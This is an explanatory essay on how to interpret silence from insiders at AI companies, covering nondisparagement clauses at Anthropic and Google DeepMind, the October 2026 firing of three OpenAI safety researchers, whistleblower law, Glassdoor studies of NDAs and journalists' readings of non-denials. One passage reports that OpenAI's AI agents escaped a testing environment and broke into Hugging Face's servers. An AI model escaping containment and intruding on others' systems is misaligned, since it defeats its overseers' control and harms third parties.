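Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, said he was confident that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked at least some employees to sign agreements that barred them from disparaging the company or revealing that restriction. He said he knew of no threat to vested equity like OpenAI's. He was relying on private information, and he declined to say how many people had signed or whether his source was breaking a contract by talking.

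A former Anthropic employee and a current one both replied that they had signed no such agreement. The former employee had left in June 2023, so his statement was useful evidence about ordinary resignations. The current employee's denial was much weaker evidence because, as another participant observed, OpenAI's current staff could have said the same, since they hadn't yet reached the exit paperwork.

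Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then replied for the company. He said that Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and was now removing them. He said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that he regretted some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

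This confirmed the core of Habryka's claim but narrowed it. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic without severance pay had probably never signed the clause, so their silence about safety is more informative than silence from someone who received it. The promise not to enforce the clause covers only safety concerns, so a former employee who wanted to complain about the treatment of junior staff, for example, would still have to consider the contract.

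Signers are now allowed to say that they signed, so an observer can ask them directly. If they refuse to answer, that is their own choice, unless they haven't heard about McCandlish's statement or don't trust it.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori worked on energy projects at Google DeepMind in London. She resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work and publicly criticised the company, although her contract barred her for life from doing so. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

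Her colleagues' reaction shows why an observer should ask what a speaker believes she may say as well as what she signed. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) describes employees checking their own contracts after Liguori left and finding similar clauses. Some of them had presumably forgotten the clause or never noticed it, so it hadn't been deterring them. The publicity may therefore have made a few people more cautious. Liguori drew the opposite lesson and told Ette Media that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries".

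The Washington Post examined one of the contracts and reported on 3 November that staff were pressing Google to remove the restriction. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of them had joined an internal discussion, where some drew comparisons with Orwell's *1984*. A Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the clause against former employees. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a spokesperson added that new contracts no longer apply the ban after employment ends, and that staff can raise safety concerns internally. Nobody has published how many people signed the older version.

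Staff want the old text removed because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure what they can say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). A new executive could withdraw the assurance, and a former employee in a dispute might have to persuade a court that it counted. One employee told the Post that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's statement still gives staff some protection, because a company that sued a critic after telling its staff it wouldn't would look terrible, and the critic's lawyer would use the promise in their defense.

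How much we can infer from a leaver's silence depends on how many leavers trust the assurance. Using the invented figures from the earlier example, if half of DeepMind's leavers trust Google and behave like free speakers, one leaver's silence lowers a 20% estimate to about 15%. If only one in ten does, the estimate falls only to 18.8%. Surveying former staff with the question "Do you think Google would sue you?" would therefore be more useful than rereading the contract.

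The executive's assurance was about former staff, not current employees, and the revised contract lifts the ban only once someone leaves the job. The two workers who spoke to the Post did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

Liguori's case is good evidence that a determined person will break the clause. It is weaker evidence about what DeepMind's safety researchers would do, because she mostly criticised contracts that were already public, including Project Nimbus (Google and Amazon's cloud deal with Israel). A researcher who revealed an unpublished test result would have to break a promise of confidentiality as well as the promise not to criticise that Liguori broke.

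### Penalties outside the contract

Barnes, the founder of METR, doubts that nondisparagement clauses are the main reason AI researchers stay quiet. In July 2024 she wrote that she had signed OpenAI's exit agreement but couldn't recall ever worrying about a financial penalty for criticising the company. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. To the extent that the clause influenced her, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

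She thought other pressures were stronger. Confidentiality agreements already forbid any criticism that draws on what a person saw inside the company, so a nondisparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public facts. AI companies also have informal power. They can be less keen to collaborate on research, enforce confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic, make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, or spread a false story about the critic's conduct. Finally, many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

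This is one person's experience, and an unusual one. Barnes had sold her OpenAI shares, so she had less to fear from the contract than most people who leave. METR can't do its work unless AI companies give it access, however, so she had more reason than most to avoid displeasing them. A former employee with $2 million in unsold shares might rank these pressures differently. But Barnes's account is a reason not to assume that former employees can speak freely just because they have no nondisparagement clause. They may still have a confidentiality agreement, a spouse at the company or a grant application under review.

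Informal penalties are also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a risky product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues with concerns of their own can tell who is right, and some of those colleagues will stay silent rather than risk being punished for speaking.

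### The October 2026 firings, date by date

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive company information.

The news came after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let METR investigate. Some people quickly connected the two stories, and the congressman Greg Casar wrote that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". That day, outsiders could properly conclude only that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety and had given a reason. Nobody outside knew what they had shared or with whom. Bloomberg reported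 that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Sharing that could be a real security problem, but an outside investigator might also need such details.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the three had not commented publicly on their dismissals by 5 October. It would have been a mistake to take this as an admission, because somebody who has just lost a job over confidential information will usually consult a lawyer, who will usually advise silence whatever the facts. If 90% of people who had broken a confidentiality rule would keep quiet for the first few days, and 80% of people who hadn't would do the same, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1. An observer who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the three had broken the rule would then move to 53%. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the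 research group LawAI, who rightly said he had no firm opinion because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

The researchers broke their silence on Thursday 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they denied mishandling sensitive information and said that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. It also reports that the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that he wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety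 ahead of its near-term interests.

The researchers knew that OpenAI had documents that could disprove a false denial, so the letter should have made an observer somewhat more likely to believe them. It should not have fully convinced anyone, because people who broke a rule often sincerely believe that they kept it, particularly when the rule is vague. The letter also showed that the earlier silence had meant little, since three people with a detailed defence had said nothing for a week.

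OpenAI answered on Friday 9 October. It said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details. That counts against the company a little, because OpenAI could publish its findings and the researchers, still under a duty of confidentiality, could not. As with the apple seller's blank label, an observer might assume that the evidence was weak. But the lack of details perhaps counts less than the company's critics supposed, because OpenAI had reasons to hold back whichever side was right, including the prospect of a lawsuit and the sensitivity of the information.

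The two accounts may also overlap. If Korbak gave METR more than his managers had authorised because he thought METR needed it, he could have broken a policy and put safety first in the same email. Asking only whether they were whistleblowers or leakers would miss that possibility.

OpenAI's remaining staff had watched three people lose their jobs over contact with an outside safety group, and OpenAI had not said publicly which act broke which rule. A careful employee would respond by saying less to all such groups. The researchers had an interest in describing their colleagues as frightened, but the fear would be reasonable even if every firing was justified. From October 2026 onwards, outsiders should therefore take less reassurance than before from the silence of OpenAI's safety staff.

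### What the law protects

An employee's legal protection depends mostly on whom they tell. Bullock explained that California's existing law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government or law enforcement, or inside their own company. It doesn't protect them when they go to private third parties or the press, and he thought it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. By that account, the three researchers would have had little protection unless they could show that OpenAI had authorised them to share the information. That dispute would be more about their job duties than about whistleblowing.

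California also has a law written for AI companies, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It forbids large AI developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger rules, note that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This would not cover a report from an engineer who thinks a model might help somebody break into one hospital's computers.

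In early December 2026, there was still no federal whistleblower law specifically for private-sector AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already uses that standard, but only for government employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, has its own version of these protections.

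The defence bill was the most likely route, because Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. The Washington Sun reported that on 3 December lawmakers were still weighing what to put in the bill about chip exports. A proposed amendment protects nobody until both chambers agree on a text that includes it and the president signs that text.

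British law protects workers, including DeepMind's London staff, who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, and the protection continues after they leave. Radar Digital notes that it has specific conditions and doesn't cover all public criticism. A former DeepMind researcher may well have protection for telling a regulator about a concealed danger, but if they tell a podcast that Google's safety culture is poor, they may have only the executive's word that Google won't sue.

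Better protection for reports to government would help the public but make public silence harder to interpret. An insider with a serious worry would have a safer option than a newspaper interview, and outsiders would seldom hear about it. Suppose half of the free insiders who would have criticised a company publicly went quietly to the attorney general instead. A free insider's public silence would then lower a 20% estimate to about 15%, rather than to 9.5%. Observers should therefore ask regulators how many reports they have received, since a regulator can often publish a count without exposing anyone.

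## Measuring how much speech a threat suppresses

The conclusion of the earlier arithmetic depended heavily on two invented figures: a 3% chance that an insider bound by a nondisparagement clause would criticise a company with a serious safety problem, and a 60% chance that an insider free to speak would. Nobody can observe what a silent person would have said without the threat, so researchers look for people in a similar position who could speak more safely, and measure how much more they said.

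One way to measure suppression is to compare how much the same group speaks before and after a restriction changes. When OpenAI released former staff from their exit agreements in 2024, an observer could have counted their public criticisms in the year before and the year after. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed how much they criticised, which is doubtful here because the release followed a scandal that gave former staff more to complain about and reporters more reason to call them.

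Another way is to compare people whose contracts forbid criticism with people who are free to speak. Google says that new DeepMind contracts no longer ban criticism after the job ends, so it may eventually be possible to compare people who leave under the old and new versions. This works only if both groups know and think similar things, but people on the new contract will mostly have joined later and seen less. The comparison is even less reliable when people choose whether to be bound. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and someone who does that probably has more to say than the typical person who signed. Using him to estimate what the signers would have said would therefore exaggerate how much the contract suppressed.

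An observer can also compare how often the same people discuss a sensitive subject and a harmless one. If former staff often write about their old employer's products but rarely about its safety work, the threat may explain the gap. This assumes they would discuss both about equally if neither could get them punished, but many people find safety testing dull or hard to explain, so the gap could appear without any threat. A severe threat can also push people to praise the safety work falsely, which closes the gap the observer is looking for.

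### What happened when three states loosened the contracts

The best evidence comes from *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026). After the #MeToo movement drew attention to contracts that hid sexual harassment, three American states stopped employers from using them to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The study compared workers before and after the laws changed, and compared those more bound by such contracts with those less bound.

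| State | In force from | What contracts could no longer hide | Applied to older contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Yes |
| New Jersey | 18 March 2019 | Claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment | No |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 | Alleged unlawful employment practices, where the employer had imposed the term without bargaining | No |

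The three economists looked for the effect on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate their employer from one to five stars and describe its "pros" and "cons" in separate boxes. They counted nondisparagement clauses as a kind of nondisclosure agreement because employers often write the two together, so their results can't show which of the two silences people more.

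Their earlier draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), describes the design in detail. It covers reviews from January 2015 to June 2021, with about 3.7 million in the main analysis. The economists couldn't see which reviewers had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so they used a 2017 survey of 33,000 workers to estimate the share of people bound by one in each of 15 industries. The estimates ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

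Comparing those industries at a single moment is misleading. Industries with a share of bound workers ten percentage points higher had average ratings about 0.09 stars higher. Suppressed complaints could explain that, but so could better jobs, since finance and professional services use these agreements heavily and employ many skilled people with bargaining power. The difference fell by about half when the economists compared people with the same job title.

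They therefore used a *triple-differences* design, which makes three subtractions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average ratings in California fell by 0.30 stars in a heavily bound industry and by 0.10 in a lightly bound one. Subtracting the two leaves 0.20 and removes anything that affected the whole state, such as new rules on harassment training introduced at about the same time. Suppose that in states without such a law, ratings in the same two industries fell by 0.05 and 0.03. That difference of 0.02 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 0.18 stars as the effect of the law.

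The design assumes that, without the laws, the gap between heavily and lightly bound industries would have changed in the same way in every state. Nobody can test that directly, but the economists found that the gaps had moved mostly in parallel in the years before the laws. The assumption would still fail if something else particularly affected the heavily bound industries in those three states. The pandemic might have done so, because California's technology companies sent so many people home.

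According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), which summarises the published results, the average employer rating fell by about 6% after the laws, or about a fifth of a star on a typical rating of 3.5. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, the "cons" section grew about 8% longer, and advice to management rose by 6%. The "pros" section stayed the same length, as we would expect if the contracts had been holding back complaints rather than opinions in general. The fall in ratings was concentrated among firms that already had low ones, which made the gap between good and bad employers easier to see.

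Reviewers also became less likely to hide who they were. The published summary gives no figure for this, but in the 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues found that the share of one- to three-star reviews that left out the writer's job title fell by about 23%, or 3.6 percentage points from an average of 16%. If the laws had only made people angrier, we might have expected them to hide more, since people who criticise an employer usually have more reason to hide. Reviewers instead became both harsher and more open, which suggests that they were less afraid.

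(Glassdoor changed its review form on some platforms just as California's law was about to take effect, and hiding a job title became less common everywhere. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the law with that drop. But the change affected heavily and lightly bound industries alike, in all the states, so the subtractions should remove most of it.)

### Did people say more, or was there more to say?

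The economists doubt that complaints rose because workplaces got worse, since the laws made misconduct harder to hide and so probably discouraged it. If employers did behave better, workers had less to complain about, and the figures understate how much speech the contracts had suppressed. But people who had been holding back old grievances may have posted them all at once, in which case the figures overstate how much people say in an ordinary year.

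News coverage of nondisclosure agreements peaked in the three states shortly before the laws took effect, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effects on ratings and on hidden job titles to that coverage. Whether to subtract that share depends on the question. Workers are freer in practice if they learn from the news that their contracts can't stop them from reporting harassment. But reading about harassment might also remind them of a bad manager, and that could have prompted the same reviews without any change in the law.

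Other records give similar but less certain results. In the draft, sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% in the three states relative to others. The rise was 33% for men and 16% for women, but the estimate for women was too imprecise to rule out no change, perhaps because their complaints had already risen the year before. The commission's data don't identify industries, so this comparison lacks the third subtraction. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found more news coverage that drew on employees, and a more negative tone, after such laws. They note that journalists may have tried harder to gather information, so the increase may only partly reflect employees' willingness to talk.

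All of this concerns speech that leaves a public or official record. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* points out that employees probably still share information by word of mouth. An outsider with friends at a company may therefore know a good deal that isn't on Glassdoor.

### Why the most useful information is the riskiest to give

Sockin and Sojourner (2023), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, describe a catch-22 in which job seekers most value the negative information in employer reviews, but fear of retaliation discourages employees from supplying it. Employees who do supply it often hide their job title or location, which makes their reviews less useful because readers can't tell whether the writer's experience applies to them.

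The working version of the study, by Sockin and Sojourner (2020), compares people who face different risks. Reviewers hid more about themselves when they wrote about a current employer than a former one, and when they worked for a small firm, where a manager could more easily guess who had written the review. The pattern held when the economists compared reviews written by the same person, so differences in how secretive people are don't explain it.

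Glassdoor requires visitors who have read enough reviews to write one before they can see more. Earlier research that Sockin and Sojourner describe found that these reviewers gave lower average ratings than volunteers. Evidently, many moderately unhappy employees don't bother or don't dare to say so until they want something in return. An observer who reads only what former AI researchers volunteer is probably seeing a sample that similarly flatters their employers.

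Employers gain from this. In the 2023 version, higher ratings brought more job applications, but only to smaller firms, where an angry manager also has the fewest employees to suspect.

### Counting the questions people skip

Political scientists can compare how often people avoid sensitive and harmless questions while a threat remains in place. In 2021, Shen and Truex proposed an index of self-censorship based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. They took the share of "don't know" and missing answers to three questions about the government, democracy and human rights, and subtracted the share for three harmless questions, such as those about life satisfaction and trust in other people. The subtraction allows for people who skip questions because they are tired or have no opinion.

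The average gap was 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. Most authoritarian countries had gaps similar to those in democracies, though China's was large in several surveys. Shen and Truex took this as a reason to doubt that people under authoritarian rule widely feign support. They acknowledged that the harshest governments don't allow the survey at all.

Shamaileh objected in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* (2024) that a strong threat may produce fewer skipped questions, because everybody knows which answer the government wants and a loyal citizen would not say "don't know". A slightly frightened critic may say "don't know", while a very frightened one says she has a great deal of confidence in the government.

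His model gives each respondent two costs, one for departing from her true opinion and one for departing from the answer the regime prefers. Each cost grows with the square of the distance. If *c* measures how much she dislikes lying and *d* how severely the regime punishes dissent, her best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (*d* × regime's answer + *c* × true opinion) ÷ (*d* + *c*)

Suppose that 1 means no confidence in the government, 3 means "don't know" and 5 means a great deal of confidence. A person's true opinion is 1 and her *c* is 0.5. With no repression she answers 1. When *d* reaches 0.5 the formula gives 3, so she says she doesn't know. When *d* is 0.9 it gives about 3.6, and the nearest available answer is 4, "quite a lot" of confidence. The index therefore rises when repression begins to frighten her, then falls as she becomes more afraid.

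Shamaileh simulated 2,000 countries whose people all held the same range of opinions. Three of these countries, a democracy, a mild autocracy and a harsh one, had identical scores on the index. In the harsh autocracy, about 42% of people privately opposed the government and none of them said so. Real surveys show a similar pattern. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3% of respondents expressed a lack of confidence in the government and fewer than 2% gave no answer. Such low figures are hard to believe of any free population.

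The objection depends on people expecting punishment for withholding praise. Shamaileh accepts that skipped questions could be a reasonable measure where a regime punishes only open dissent. Most nondisparagement clauses are closer to that case, because they don't penalise silence. But an employee who wants a promotion may well feel obliged to sound enthusiastic, so the number of subjects she avoids is a poor measure of her fear.

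### Hiding one answer in a list

A *list experiment* tries to make honesty safer by asking people how many items on a list apply to them, without asking which ones. In *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, researchers gave a random half of their respondents a list of three wartime experiences: having to leave home, being part of a prisoner exchange and seeing someone killed. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth item, being subjected to sexual violence.

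A woman who answers "two" reveals almost nothing, because she could be counting any two items. But the random split should make the two halves alike on average, so any difference between their average counts must come from the extra item. If the short list averaged 0.90 and the long one 1.05, about 15% of people would have had the sensitive experience. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that she had it, so researchers try to choose harmless items that are unlikely to all apply to the same person.

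The method assumes that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people count the others, and that people trust the count to hide their answer about that item. *Can you repeat the question?* notes that counting is an extra burden, and that there is mixed evidence on whether such lists make people more honest.

List experiments also need many respondents. If individual counts typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Asking the same people directly would have a margin of about 2 points, though they might lie. With 40 former employees of an AI company, the list experiment's margin would be about 56 points, which is too wide to be useful.

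*Political repression motivates anti-government violence*, a study of authoritarian Belarus, used a more efficient version of the list experiment. Each participant completed two list experiments about violence against the government and saw the sensitive item in one of them, so nobody's answers served only as a baseline. The participants were people at EHU, a Belarusian university in exile in Lithuania. They also answered direct questions about how willing they would be to use violence for a political cause and to tell a friend that it could be justified, on a scale from 0 ("would never do this") to 6 ("would certainly do this"). The study found little evidence that they under-reported their intentions when asked directly, which is a reason not to assume that everyone under a repressive government lies in surveys. But people connected to a university in exile may be less afraid than other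 Belarusians, and list experiments are noisy enough that they could easily miss a small amount of lying.

### Fear and futility

Many people stay silent because they think speaking would achieve nothing. *The Sound of Silence* (2016), a white paper from Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, reports on a survey of federal employees in which about one in five had experienced harassment at work and few of those had taken action. Of those who hadn't spoken up, 54% felt that speaking up would make no difference and 45% feared reprisal.

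An employee can both fear reprisal and think speaking is pointless, and the two percentages don't show how many gave both reasons. If nobody did, removing the fear could lead up to 45% of the silent employees to speak. If everyone who feared reprisal also thought speaking was pointless, removing the fear might lead none of them to speak. A stronger whistleblower law could therefore fail to produce more reports even if it removed every threat, and that wouldn't show there had been nothing to report.

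People can also stay silent for ordinary reasons. *Does it matter what your reasons are when deciding to disclose* asked workers why they had not told their employer about a disability. About 52% said there was no point because nothing could be done, and 37% worried about losing their job. But 76% said they could manage their condition without telling anyone. A survey that asked only about fear would have missed this reason, the most common of the three.

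People who are free to speak may also stay silent because they expect speaking to change nothing. An engineer who has watched her managers ignore three warnings may not give a fourth, even if she has signed no agreement to stay quiet. Her silence is less reassuring than that of a colleague who expects people to listen. It therefore helps to ask former staff whether speaking up would have changed anything, as well as what they would have risked by it.

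### Turning a measured effect into a range

We can use the 24% rise in harassment mentions to replace the invented 3% with a rough estimate. Suppose the laws freed everyone bound by the contracts, and the number of reviews stayed the same. For every 100 mentions before the laws, there were 124 after, so the contracts had been suppressing 24. If 60% of workers had signed, about 74 of the 124 would have come from them. Before the laws, they made only about 50, or 68% of the mentions they would have made if free.

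The estimate depends on the share of workers who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. HR Dive reports a survey in which about 45% of American workers said they were subject to one. If 45% had signed, the same 24 missing mentions came from fewer people, who must have been speaking at only 57% of the free rate. If 60% had signed and publicity caused 30% of the rise, those who signed were speaking at 76% of the free rate.

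The table applies these percentages to the earlier example, in which a free insider criticises a good company 5% of the time and the observer initially puts the chance of a hidden problem at 20%.

| Insider | Chance of criticising a bad company | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 60% | 9.5% |
| Bound, speaks at 76% of the free rate | 46% | 12.4% |
| Bound, speaks at 68% of the free rate | 41% | 13.3% |
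| Bound, speaks at 57% of the free rate | 34% | 14.5% |
| Bound, invented figure used earlier | 3% | 19.7% |

A bound insider's silence is still fairly reassuring under the Glassdoor figures, but it gives almost no reassurance under the invented one. The invented figure is probably closer for a senior AI researcher, because Glassdoor's reviewers are anonymous and she would be speaking under her own name, perhaps with millions of dollars at stake. The state laws also freed people to discuss only unlawful conduct, and some reviewers won't have known about them, so even the reviews posted after the laws don't show what people would say if they were fully free to speak. Glassdoor's reviewers do face some risk, since employers have brought more than 100 lawsuits to make the site reveal their identities. For a junior employee with no shares who could post anonymously, the middle rows of the table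 are a sensible starting point.

How often free insiders speak matters just as much, and futility could easily lower that rate. Suppose a free insider would criticise a bad company only 30% of the time, because half of those who would have spoken think nobody will listen. Her silence then lowers the estimate only to 15.6%, and the silence of a bound insider, who speaks at 68% of that rate, lowers it to 17.1%. Finding out whether a silent insider signed the contract would therefore change the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the observer would learn more by finding out how the company treated the last person who complained.

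## How journalists read what is left unsaid

Reporters usually get a partial answer, a refusal with a reason, or a warm remark about something else rather than complete silence, and they have to decide what the missing part means. Surveys can show how much a threat suppresses speech across thousands of people, but a reporter interpreting one statement has only its wording and what she knows about the person who gave it.

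### Why an omission can carry meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation normally expect each other to cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. A listener who assumes that the speaker is doing this can learn from what the speaker leaves out.

In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who wants a job in philosophy. He writes only that the pupil has excellent English and came to tutorials regularly. The employer infers the rest by ruling out other explanations for the omission. The teacher isn't refusing to cooperate, or he wouldn't have written at all. He knows how good the pupil is at philosophy, because he taught him, and he knows that the employer wants to hear about it. So he must be reluctant to write that the pupil is no good at it.

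If any of those steps fails, the conclusion fails too. Grice imagines someone planning a trip through France who asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The vague answer suggests only that the person answering doesn't know the town.

Grice distinguishes openly refusing to say more from quietly giving less information than the listener needs, which is liable to mislead. A speaker may *opt out* by saying, for example, "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." The listener then has no reason to assume that the speaker is giving all the information the exchange requires, so the usual inference from an omission no longer holds.

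Under a self-concealing clause, the researcher with the farewell post can't opt out by saying that she isn't free to speak, so her readers still assume that she is cooperating and think the omission reflects her opinion. Grice also allowed that several explanations may fit an omission equally well, which makes what the speaker implied indefinite.

### Damning with faint praise

A reference that praises only a candidate's punctuality can leave the reader with a lower opinion of him than no reference would, even though punctuality is a good quality. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, argue that this happens because the reader expected important evidence and didn't find it.

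Their earlier conference paper, *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), set out the mathematics and tested it. A referee can say that James is good at mathematics, say that he isn't, or not mention it. Their formula treats silence like the missing praise in the earlier arithmetic. The reader's opinion of James's mathematical ability falls if referees are more likely to skip the subject for a weak pupil than for a strong one.

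The inference therefore depends on the referee. A kind but honest teacher would mention James's talent if he had any and say nothing if he didn't, so the omission is strong evidence that he lacks it. A referee who knows nothing about James's mathematics would skip the subject either way. A referee who enjoys finding fault would mention a weakness, so the omission might even count in James's favor.

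An omission is also stronger evidence when readers expect the source to be complete. A timetable lists every stop, so a passenger who doesn't find Oxford among the stops of the 12:45 from Cardiff to London can be confident that the train won't stop there. Readers don't expect a farewell post to list everything its author thinks, so they can infer less from what it leaves out.

In the experiment, 95 students at Cardiff University read an application from a fictional James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle University. They rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and rated him again. For one group, the reference came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his A-level course, and said only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". A second group read the same words from a personal tutor who met him once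 a term. For a third group, the teacher praised his mathematical ability in detail before adding the remark about punctuality.

The remark significantly lowered James's rating when the teacher wrote nothing else. It had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, and it raised the rating when it followed the teacher's praise. One student explained that the referee "left out lots of information about his ability".

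Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if James had it and if he didn't. Among 62 students who had read only the weak remark, four gave answers that shouldn't produce the effect according to the formula, and none of the four showed it. Across the 62, the formula's predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the students' actual ratings, a real but loose relationship that accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

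The students allowed for the tutor's ignorance because they had read that he barely knew James. The experiment didn't include a referee whom the school had forbidden to discuss ability. Readers can't make a similar allowance for a contract they have never heard of, so they are likely to treat a gagged expert as the students treated James's teacher.

### Four steps for reading a statement

Clayman's deputy secretary denied only *widespread* exposure. An answer like that is easier to notice when reading it than when hearing it. Suppose a reporter asks an AI company, "Did you release the March model before finishing its biological weapons test?" A spokesperson replies, "We have never released a model that failed a safety test."

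1. Write down the exact question. This one asks whether the company had finished a particular test by a particular day.
2. Mark the part that the reply answers. Here there is none, because the reply is about failed tests and an unfinished test has no result.
3. List the narrower claims that the wording leaves open. The company may have skipped the test, run out of time, or tested an earlier version of the model. It may also have finished the test properly and drafted a careless sentence, and that possibility belongs on the list with the others.
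4. Ask again with the gap closed: "On the day of the release, had you completed that test on the version you released?"

The fourth step usually reveals the most. Press officers write in a hurry, often about work they don't understand, so one loose reply is weak evidence of concealment. If they answer the precise question with another reply about failed tests, carelessness is a much less likely explanation. A plain "yes" is also useful because a leaked document could later prove it false.

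Reporters on the Watergate scandal, which brought down President Richard Nixon, called replies like the spokesperson's "non-denial denials." According to James M. Perry in *Watergate Case Study*, these were official statements that sounded like denials but, on careful reading, didn't contradict the story.

### "Declined to comment" and "did not respond"

A person who declines to comment has opted out, in Grice's sense. She has answered no part of the question, so every possibility remains open, and asking it again rarely helps. It is more useful to ask whether she ever comments on this subject and whether she did last time.

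Perry describes a refusal to comment from the first days of Watergate. Police caught five men in the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972, and two of them had Howard Hunt's name in their address books. Bob Woodward of the Washington Post rang Hunt and asked why. Hunt said "Good God," paused, said he had no comment because the matter was "under adjudication", and slammed down the phone. An innocent man with a cautious lawyer could have given the same reason, so the "no comment" was very weak evidence. The "Good God" was slightly stronger evidence, and the address books were far stronger than either. A grand jury indicted Hunt that September.

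"Did not respond" may not mean that someone refused to comment. The email may have gone to someone on holiday, or the reporter may have sent it twenty minutes before publication. The reporter can make a refusal easier to distinguish from a missed message by trying a second route, such as a phone call, and setting a reasonable deadline. She should also tell readers how long the person had to reply. Without that information, readers should infer almost nothing from the phrase.

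### "Can neither confirm nor deny"

In March 1975, news organisations reported that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, supposedly a private research ship, belonged to the United States government. The CIA was using it to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, though the public had been willing to believe that the businessman Howard Hughes was using it to mine the seabed. Other reports said that the CIA had pressed editors to keep the story quiet. Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, requested the agency's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA replied that its involvement could "neither be confirmed nor denied".

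Lawyers still call this a Glomar response. ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* explains that admitting the records existed would have revealed the ship's connection to the CIA. An ordinary "no comment" on their contents would have revealed it too, by implying that the records existed.

Refusing to confirm or deny a rumour protects a secret only if the agency also gives that reply when there is no secret. Imagine that reporters ask an agency about 100 rumoured programmes, of which 10 are real. If it truthfully denies the 90 false rumours and refuses to confirm or deny the other 10, each refusal reveals a real programme. If it refuses to confirm or deny all 100, the chance that any one of them is real stays at 10%. If it gives that reply for all 10 real programmes and 30 of the false ones, and denies the remaining 60, a rumour that it refuses to confirm or deny has a 25% chance of being true.

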